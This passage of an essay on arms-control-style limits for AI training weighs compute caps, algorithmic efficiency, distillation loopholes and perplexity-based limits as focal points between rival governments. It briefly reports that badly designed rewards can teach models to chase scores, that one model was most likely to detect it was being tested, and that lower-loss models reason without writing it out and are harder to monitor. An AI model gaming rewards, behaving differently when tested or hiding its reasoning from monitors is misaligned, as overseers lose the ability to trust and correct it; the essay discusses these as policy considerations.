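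Rival states have also agreed to unequal ceilings. China might point to SALT I and ask for a higher limit than the United States to make up for its weaker chips. The United States might prefer a higher limit for itself, as in the 5:5:3 ratio with Japan. According to Troitskiy's account of arms control, the two governments would spend most of their time on the ratio between their limits. They might then agree on a number without much difficulty, in which case choosing a round one would save them a few days but would not determine whether they reached a treaty.

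Inspectors would also find operations harder to count than ships or missile silos, because a finished model does not show how many operations went into training it. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers, which satellites could photograph, but not warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile.

Negotiators who followed that example would limit chips or data centres instead of training compute, and developers would then have a strong incentive to get more out of every chip.

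## How long a compute figure keeps its meaning

Because algorithms and training data keep getting better, models would keep improving under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP even if both governments fully complied. The governments might settle on 10^26 because it was the obvious number, then find a few years later that it no longer prevented anything they were worried about.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for such improvements. Suppose a new method lets developers reach a given ability with a third of the operations they used to need. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method is then worth 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year:

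effective compute = actual compute × (yearly factor)^years

If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log10(r) years. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI cites, that takes 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives 1 ÷ 0.778, or about 1.3 years. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a training run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP using the algorithms available when the agreement began.

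| Years since the start | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 7.8 × 10^29 |

President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, about three years ago. If training efficiency has tripled each year since, developers can now achieve with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP what would have taken 10^26 then. If it has grown sixfold each year, they need only about 4.6 × 10^23. To preserve the order's original meaning, officials would have had to lower the threshold by more than one power of ten at the lower rate and more than two at the higher rate.

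Real progress is less regular than this. Gains come in jumps when someone discovers a better method, so an average over several years may be a poor guide to the next year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. A cap on the size of training runs would not directly limit algorithmic progress. It might slow it a little, since developers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale, but they could still run as many smaller experiments as they could afford.

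### What Anthropic disclosed

In Kaplan's article on loss, Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

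Anthropic's low figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, as backslashN pointed out and the company clarified. Anthropic is also not short of computing power. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1% of that quarter's bill. Much of the money presumably goes to serving customers, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

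For at least one leading developer, 10^26 no longer separates frontier models from the rest, although the California and New York laws still use it that way. 机器之心 reports that since June Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

A government gives up little by accepting a cap of 10^26 operations if its developers can stay at the frontier below that level, so the cap becomes easier to agree on as it becomes less useful. A limit on operations alone also favours whichever side has the better algorithms. If the United States proposed 10^26, Chinese negotiators might reasonably wonder whether American companies no longer needed more.

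backslashN, who thought this was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, gave the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Its reasoning was that this would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, so a pause could not last as long.

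Under the earlier assumptions about hidden chips, a secret site with 10,000 H100s now needs four months to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A year later, it could get the same result in 39 days if algorithms had improved threefold, or 19 days if they had improved sixfold.

Vladimir Nesov, the reader who replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above 10^26 FLOP, was less alarmed. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that training methods have since become about three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5 today, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If these estimates are right, a cap at 10^26 would still constrain the very largest training runs, but perhaps only for another year or two.

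### What the count leaves out

Even if adjusted for better algorithms, a figure that counts only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended, would now miss a good deal of the work that makes a model capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

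Negotiators could count compute from every stage of training, as California does, but inspectors would find that harder to check. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which from outside the data centre looks much like answering customers' questions. A developer could plausibly describe some of its training as customer use.

Distillation is harder to count fairly. A developer could use a model from before the cap to teach any number of smaller ones, each well under the limit. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly by distilling a larger Mythos model. If a student typically took 3% of its teacher's compute, as DistilBERT did, the student of a 10^27 teacher would count as only 3 × 10^25. It is doubtful that such an early and small model is typical. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close this loophole,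 but it would also ban every student of a teacher above the cap, including tiny and harmless ones.

Training compute excludes the compute a model uses at run time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises about a hundredfold. The resulting answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A country with plenty of chips could therefore respond to a cap on training compute by having its permitted models generate more reasoning, or by running more of them at once.

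### Lowering the cap in steps

The most direct way to offset algorithmic progress is to lower the cap over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments could keep the cap's effective level roughly steady by lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 after 2.1 years and to 10^24 after 4.2. If they became six times as efficient each year, the same two steps would come after 1.3 and 2.6 years.

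Steps of ten are coarse, because just before each one the cap would allow ten times the effective compute that it allowed at the start. Dividing the cap by three every year would be smoother, and if progress were threefold a year, it would cancel out that progress almost exactly. But it would also produce figures that aren't obvious choices, such as 1.1 × 10^25 in the second year, unless negotiators rounded them to a series like 10^26, 3 × 10^25 and 10^25.

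Each step down also makes cheating easier, because a secret site needs only a tenth as long to exceed the new cap as the old one, whatever algorithms it uses. Breaking the agreement openly would become more tempting too. If the cap had fallen to 10^24 and one side went back to 10^26, it could use the latest methods to train a model with 100 times the compute its rival was allowed.

MIRI proposes restricting research to slow algorithmic progress. If restrictions cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a power of ten would last about 5.7 years instead of 2.1, and governments would have to renegotiate the number much less often. But research would be harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because a new algorithm may start as a few lines of code that a researcher tests on a small model. Governments would have to police publications, laboratories and perhaps conversations,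 which would be far more intrusive, and each would have reason to suspect that the other's researchers were continuing in secret.

A scheduled review would be less intrusive. Negotiators could agree to meet every two years and reset the cap according to how far algorithms had advanced, but they would probably disagree about how far that was. After two years, a government that believed in threefold progress a year would want to divide 10^26 by nine, giving 1.1 × 10^25, while one that believed in sixfold progress would want to divide it by 36, giving 2.8 × 10^24. The nearest powers of ten on a logarithmic scale are 10^25 and 10^24, so a technical argument about rates would become an argument about the exponent. The best evidence would also be held by companies that prefer to keep it secret, and outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute despite a strong interest in getting it right.

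The rule for what happens when a review fails could matter more than how often reviews take place. If the old cap stayed in force, the side that benefited as it became less effective could refuse to agree on a new one. If the cap instead fell by a power of ten unless both sides chose otherwise, that side would need its rival's agreement to prevent the reduction. A government that expected to have the better algorithms would probably resist an automatic reduction from the start.

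### Whether a moving number can be focal

A focal point only has to stand out when the parties choose it. Two governments could both know that 10^26 would become a weak limit within a few years and still converge on it because neither had a better suggestion. This would affect short agreements least. Over six months, threefold yearly progress raises the cap's effective value by about 70%, and sixfold progress raises it by about 145%.

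For a longer agreement, the rule for changing the number could itself be focal. "One power of ten every two years" is easy to remember, and the next limit is never in doubt because it is always the next power of ten down. The rule also comes close to the threefold estimate. It would be much less suitable for a government that believed in sixfold progress, since a power of ten would then last about 16 months, which isn't a natural interval for a treaty.

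Some evidence suggests that experts find it natural to change a threshold by a whole power of ten. Anthropic wants to lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, and the recommendation for the European threshold would raise it from 10^25 to 10^26. Either change alone would make the two thresholds match, so precedent may explain the proposals just as well as roundness does.

Schelling's argument about concessions suggests caution about revising a limit. Once both sides have changed the number, each has shown that it will accept another, so neither can as easily insist that there is no other obvious place to stop. Officials may then prefer to leave an outdated figure alone, so the quality that makes a number easy to agree on could also keep it in use for too long. California's legislature used 10^26 in SB 53 in 2025, two years after the executive order, although the same number of operations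 could already train a considerably more capable model.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal avoids part of this problem because it measures what a developer got out of its compute. A better algorithm that leaves the operation count unchanged still shows up as a lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a staff member at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, called this a much better direction than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

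Loss is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each next token in a text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two such tokens. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it is zero for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

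Pachocki argues that AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, in a passage on limits quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be, and expects current ways of checking a model's behaviour to work less well by then. Before crossing the first limit, developers might have to reach milestones such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Readers are likely to remember the figure of 0.70, although Pachocki does not say that the first limit should be set there.

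Developers could soon reach a loss of 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. Two governments would be unlikely to finish negotiating in two and a half months. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small body of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact.

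### Objections to a loss limit

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. One objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
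| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. So a loss limit accounts for better pre-training algorithms but can still go out of date as post-training improves.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. For example, they could change how training winds down or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for a low loss. But to lower its scores on practical tests, it would have to lie or sell a worse product.

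The objection with the most serious consequences is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, larger ones behaved somewhat better, with the misconduct score falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. More pre-training also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

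The AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, took a more favourable view. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple version of the idea would do some good, but less than other proposals. As an extreme example of cheating, they describe a company training a model never to output the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful as before, but its measured perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might leave real doubt about whether a company was cheating.

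They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. Someone could steal these algorithms, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit ended. They would therefore also restrict progress in pre-training algorithms, which resembles MIRI's remedy for compute caps. They also think that later training alone might turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

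### A round number on two scales

One weakness of loss as a focal point is that each company measures it on its own scale. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.732 for OpenAI's. Even the first Claude, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. If the limit were 0.70 on each company's own scale, Anthropic would have crossed it before OpenAI released GPT-4.

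The scales differ partly because the companies test on different text and partly, as Davidmanheim explains, because Anthropic divides words into more tokens, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.70, for a total loss of 910. If another company splits the same passage into 1,800 tokens and predicts it equally well, its average loss is 0.51. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard, and Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could easily create a shared test. But on a common scale, 0.70 would become a different number, probably not a round one.

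OpenAI's window does contain one mathematically special figure. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, a perplexity of exactly 2, or one bit per token, corresponds to a loss of 0.693, which is between 0.68 and 0.70. An engineer looking for a natural stopping point might well choose it. However, it depends on its unit as much as 10^26 does, because with a different way of splitting words into tokens, a perplexity of 2 would correspond to a different level of ability. On Anthropic's scale, the next conspicuous figure would be a loss of 0.20, which has no particular connection with 0.70 on OpenAI's.

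Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track how finished models perform on tests, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. That would give a fuller picture of the danger, but negotiators would have to settle several thresholds instead of one. Kaplan would have independent evaluators inside the companies make the measurements. Rival governments would find this much harder to arrange than a count of chips, because checking a loss figure means running tests on the other country's unreleased models.
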